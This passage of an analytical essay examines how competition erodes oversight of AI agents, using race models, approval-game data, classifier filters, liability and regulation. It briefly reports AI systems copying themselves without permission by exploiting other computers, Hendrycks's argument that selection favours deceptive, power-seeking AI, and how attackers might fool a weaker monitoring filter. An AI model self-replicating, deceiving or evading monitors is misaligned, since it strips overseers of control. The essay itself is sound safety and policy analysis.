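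People can do much better than 13.6% when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. At that rate, the channel in the example would prevent $6.63 of harm at a cost of $3.50. The game is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the players chose to play, knew that some commands were malicious and made only about ten decisions each. A programmer at work has none of those advantages. But the game suggests that r depends heavily on the situation, which designers can change.

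### Two arguments that competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, called q here because s already stands for the operator's share of harm. A team's score is its capability minus q, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

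Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth q × e, so the team gains xqe/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by x, which costs it x/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

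q = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle on q = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on q = 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five settle on q = 0.4.

The model assumes a single prize, one decision per team, a disaster that is equally bad for all teams, and no customers or regulator. It also fixes how much speed a team gains by cutting safety, although engineers can change that. If precautions slowed teams only a fifth as much, the formula would become q = 5µ / (e × n), and five teams at maximum enmity would go from 20% safety to full safety. They would be just as hostile, but cutting corners would no longer gain them enough speed to be worthwhile. Something similar happened when brokers moved their risk checks onto specialised chips,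 and when Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers need.

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are subject to natural selection, which doesn't depend on anyone's calculations. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks expects that people will check AI systems' work carefully at first, but that companies will remove the checks to save effort after months or years in which nothing needs correcting. As evidence, he cites the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, to deep learning, which is more capable but harder to inspect.

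Unfiltered stock trading fits this pattern well. Aite's estimates imply that the ratio of unfiltered to other trading grew by about 58% a year between 2005 and 2009. If the ratio had kept growing at that pace, unfiltered trading would have reached 79% of US volume by 2013. The SEC intervened first, so we don't know whether growth would have slowed by itself.

Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, which deceive people and seek power. Oversight can erode even if he is wrong about that. Brokers lost business because they checked orders, and none of the computer programs involved had desires.

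### What buyers can select for

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people choose which AI systems to develop and copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and so can select for obedience. Competition doesn't prevent this if buyers want safety. Airlines have become much safer while competing for passengers, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. Boudry and Friederich attribute such results to customers' preferences, strict regulation and liability. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers understand it less well than engineers understand a reactor.

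In these cases, vendors had more reason to improve their products when customers bore the harm and could see it. CrowdStrike changed how it released updates after a failure that was obvious to its customers. The makers of traffic-inspection devices had less reason to improve, because their customers couldn't easily see that the devices weakened encryption.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a similar point about AI in general in *Reply to Boudry*. People can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. This is true, but a dog's viciousness usually shows in daily life, while a system that fails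 once in 100,000 uses can seem safe to almost every customer.

According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and his co-authors had earlier separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In an ecosystem scenario, customers, regulators and courts could no longer decide which systems spread. Müller's group and Boudry both think this would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. They disagree about how close such a scenario is. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, while Boudry regards today's systems as fully domesticated.

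### When rivals hold back without a rule

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Both prefer the slower pace if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. Even then, either firm may race, because it gains more by speeding up while its rival waits than it would if both sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

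Stock brokers before 2010 look like the low-danger case. In the model, rivals also hold back more easily if safety research is faster or if they care more about future profits.

The two models give opposite results on openness. In the one by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams at maximum enmity (µ = 1) face a 67% chance of disaster if they can see each other's capability, compared with 50% if they know nothing about capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams decide once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other. Operators of oversight channels revise them all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, which supports openness, is probably the better guide.

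### What each technical remedy costs and where it fails

An operator can make a check less burdensome by placing it where the action happens. There it needs no long-distance link and can detect what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes moving control over coding agents' file operations into the file system, which would help with commands whose wording doesn't reveal which files they will change. But someone has to build such a check for every place where harm can occur. A file system can't stop an agent from sending a rude email, and Knight Capital's checks were useless because the fault occurred at a later stage.

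Limits set in advance also work without a link. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), real-time oversight may be infeasible for groups of interacting AI agents, which may need guardrails before deployment. Anthropic has built some fixed limits into auto mode, whose classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such limits need regular maintenance, block some legitimate work and miss any danger their designers didn't foresee.

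Using a quick filter to decide which actions need a thorough review saves most of the reviewing effort. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, as Vorwerck reports. But the reviewer never sees what the filter lets through. If the filter and the reviewer each catch 90% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch only 81%. An attacker may also need to fool only the filter, which is usually the less capable of the two.

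Human review takes little time if people review only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take four minutes, while approving every action would take more than eight hours. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software development, so the share may be higher elsewhere. Even if 5% of actions were irreversible, reviewing only those would avoid 95% of the approvals.

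Rare requests don't guarantee careful answers, since the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe leaves people least prepared for rare events. Reviewers also need time and information, which they can lack even when a decision is among the hardest to reverse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and other reporting, describes officers who approved an AI system's military targets in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had chosen the target.

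After-the-fact review adds no delay but can't prevent harm, so it is most useful alongside another check. It can show how often actions are harmful and how many harmful actions the other check misses, which operators would otherwise have to guess.

Hardening a link usually reduces performance somewhat, as adding a cable to a drone does. Attackers can then look for another weakness, as spies did with encrypted apps. Hardening also doesn't help a reviewer who is tired or has too many requests.

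Spare capacity helps with surges but is expensive on ordinary days. In the invented robotaxi example, the company would need 30 assistants instead of ten to answer every request during the blackout, and on a normal day those 30 would be busy only a sixth of the time. Several cities could share a reserve if their emergencies came at different times. With AI agents, demand keeps growing, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that it compounds with the number of agents. Hiring more reviewers is therefore a temporary solution at best, and reducing the number of questions, as Waymo did, lasts longer.

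### Rules that bind every rival

All these remedies have drawbacks, so a firm that adopts one alone may still lose customers. A rule that applies to every firm in the market removes that disadvantage, as the SEC's rule did for brokers.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled three competing AI companies to estimate the value of a common rule. Without a rule, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing used to improve capability lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and tuned the model to produce a fast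 race, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages.

Judging by the model, a rule also has to apply to whatever the companies are competing on. If every company must spend 25% of its computing on safety but may still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to change the race. The audits could still make each company more careful.

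A rule can also preserve a bad check. For example, a law requiring a person to approve every command could force users to keep prompts whose burden outweighs their benefit. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as a minimum catch rate in tests with planted errors, and letting firms decide how to achieve it.

The SEC could enforce its rule because it can inspect brokers, fine them and put them out of business. Nobody has that power over two armies at war. Even if someone did, requiring both armies to keep a pilot in control of their drones would not be enough. A common rule cancels the disadvantage for brokers because a check places about the same burden on each broker whatever the others do. A drone's radio link is a disadvantage because the enemy jams it, and if both armies agreed to keep a pilot in control, each would gain even more from jamming the other's links.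 The agreement would have to restrict jamming too, and neither army would willingly give up a defence against incoming drones.

Enemies sometimes agree on limits, usually where each can check what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union could count missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a drone's software chooses its own targets, and an army could change that software after an inspection. Enmity can also make rivals less careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where two teams go from full precautions to half when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. Unlike a firm, which can usually accept second place, an army may regard the enemy's victory as the disaster to avoid.

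The United States had its own reason to install locks on its nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised launch could have brought Soviet retaliation, so it didn't need an agreement with its enemy. Restraint in war is most likely when its failure would hurt an army's own side, and least likely when it would hurt only the enemy's civilians.

### Making operators pay

Liability raises s, the share of the harm an operator bears, but unlike a rigid rule, it leaves the operator free to choose its checks and replace poor ones. In the original worked example, with a 90% catch rate, an operator keeps the channel if it bears at least 39% of the harm ($3.50 out of $9). Halving the cost of delay lowers that threshold to 28%, so less liability is needed when checks are cheaper.

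The threat of having to pay for an accident can influence a company before one happens. Nuro's engineers hated approving permission prompts, but the company thought letting them skip permissions was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. That gave one of its engineers a reason to build a filter instead.

Liability is limited by what the operator can pay. If a firm with $50 million causes $1 billion of damage, it bears at most 5% of the loss, however strict the law. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks the firm's controls and charges more when they are weak. Liability also works only if victims can trace the harm. An airline can hardly hide a crash, but a telephone customer may never learn that an intruder was listening. Courts can also do little about a foreign government that fires drones at a city.

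Even an operator that bears all the harm may take bad risks when it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices came from fear of falling behind as well as a taste for risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a game of this kind. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each unsafe move raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end, but that loss does not affect its rival's winnings. The reckless company therefore bears the loss from its own failure, as it would under perfect liability, yet a player who is far behind may still gamble. These are simple games, and managers with real money at stake may behave differently, but MF Global and Knight Capital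 also stood to bear nearly all of their own losses and still lacked working controls.

### Were the cases chosen because they were dramatic?

Most of the eight cases became well known because something went badly wrong. A check that works for 30 years rarely makes the news, so these cases can't show how often competition destroys oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that operators drop 50 of 1,000 checks, and that half of the dropped checks become famous but only 1% of the others do. The famous cases would then include 25 dropped checks and about ten surviving ones. Someone who studied only those would conclude that operators drop more than 70% of checks, when the true figure is 5%.

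Aviation and nuclear power are useful counterexamples, since both became safer over decades while companies competed. But Boudry and Friederich chose those examples to make a point, too. Quiet failures are also missing from the record. Reviewers may have been approving things without reading them for years, and nobody will write about it until an accident happens.

The bias distorts comparisons within a case less. Brokers with and without checks competed for the same clients, and Anthropic's testers and its classifier evaluated the same commands. Those results don't depend on how famous the case became, although they may not apply elsewhere. To find out how common selection against oversight is, researchers would have to list the checks in an industry before knowing which would survive, and then follow them all.
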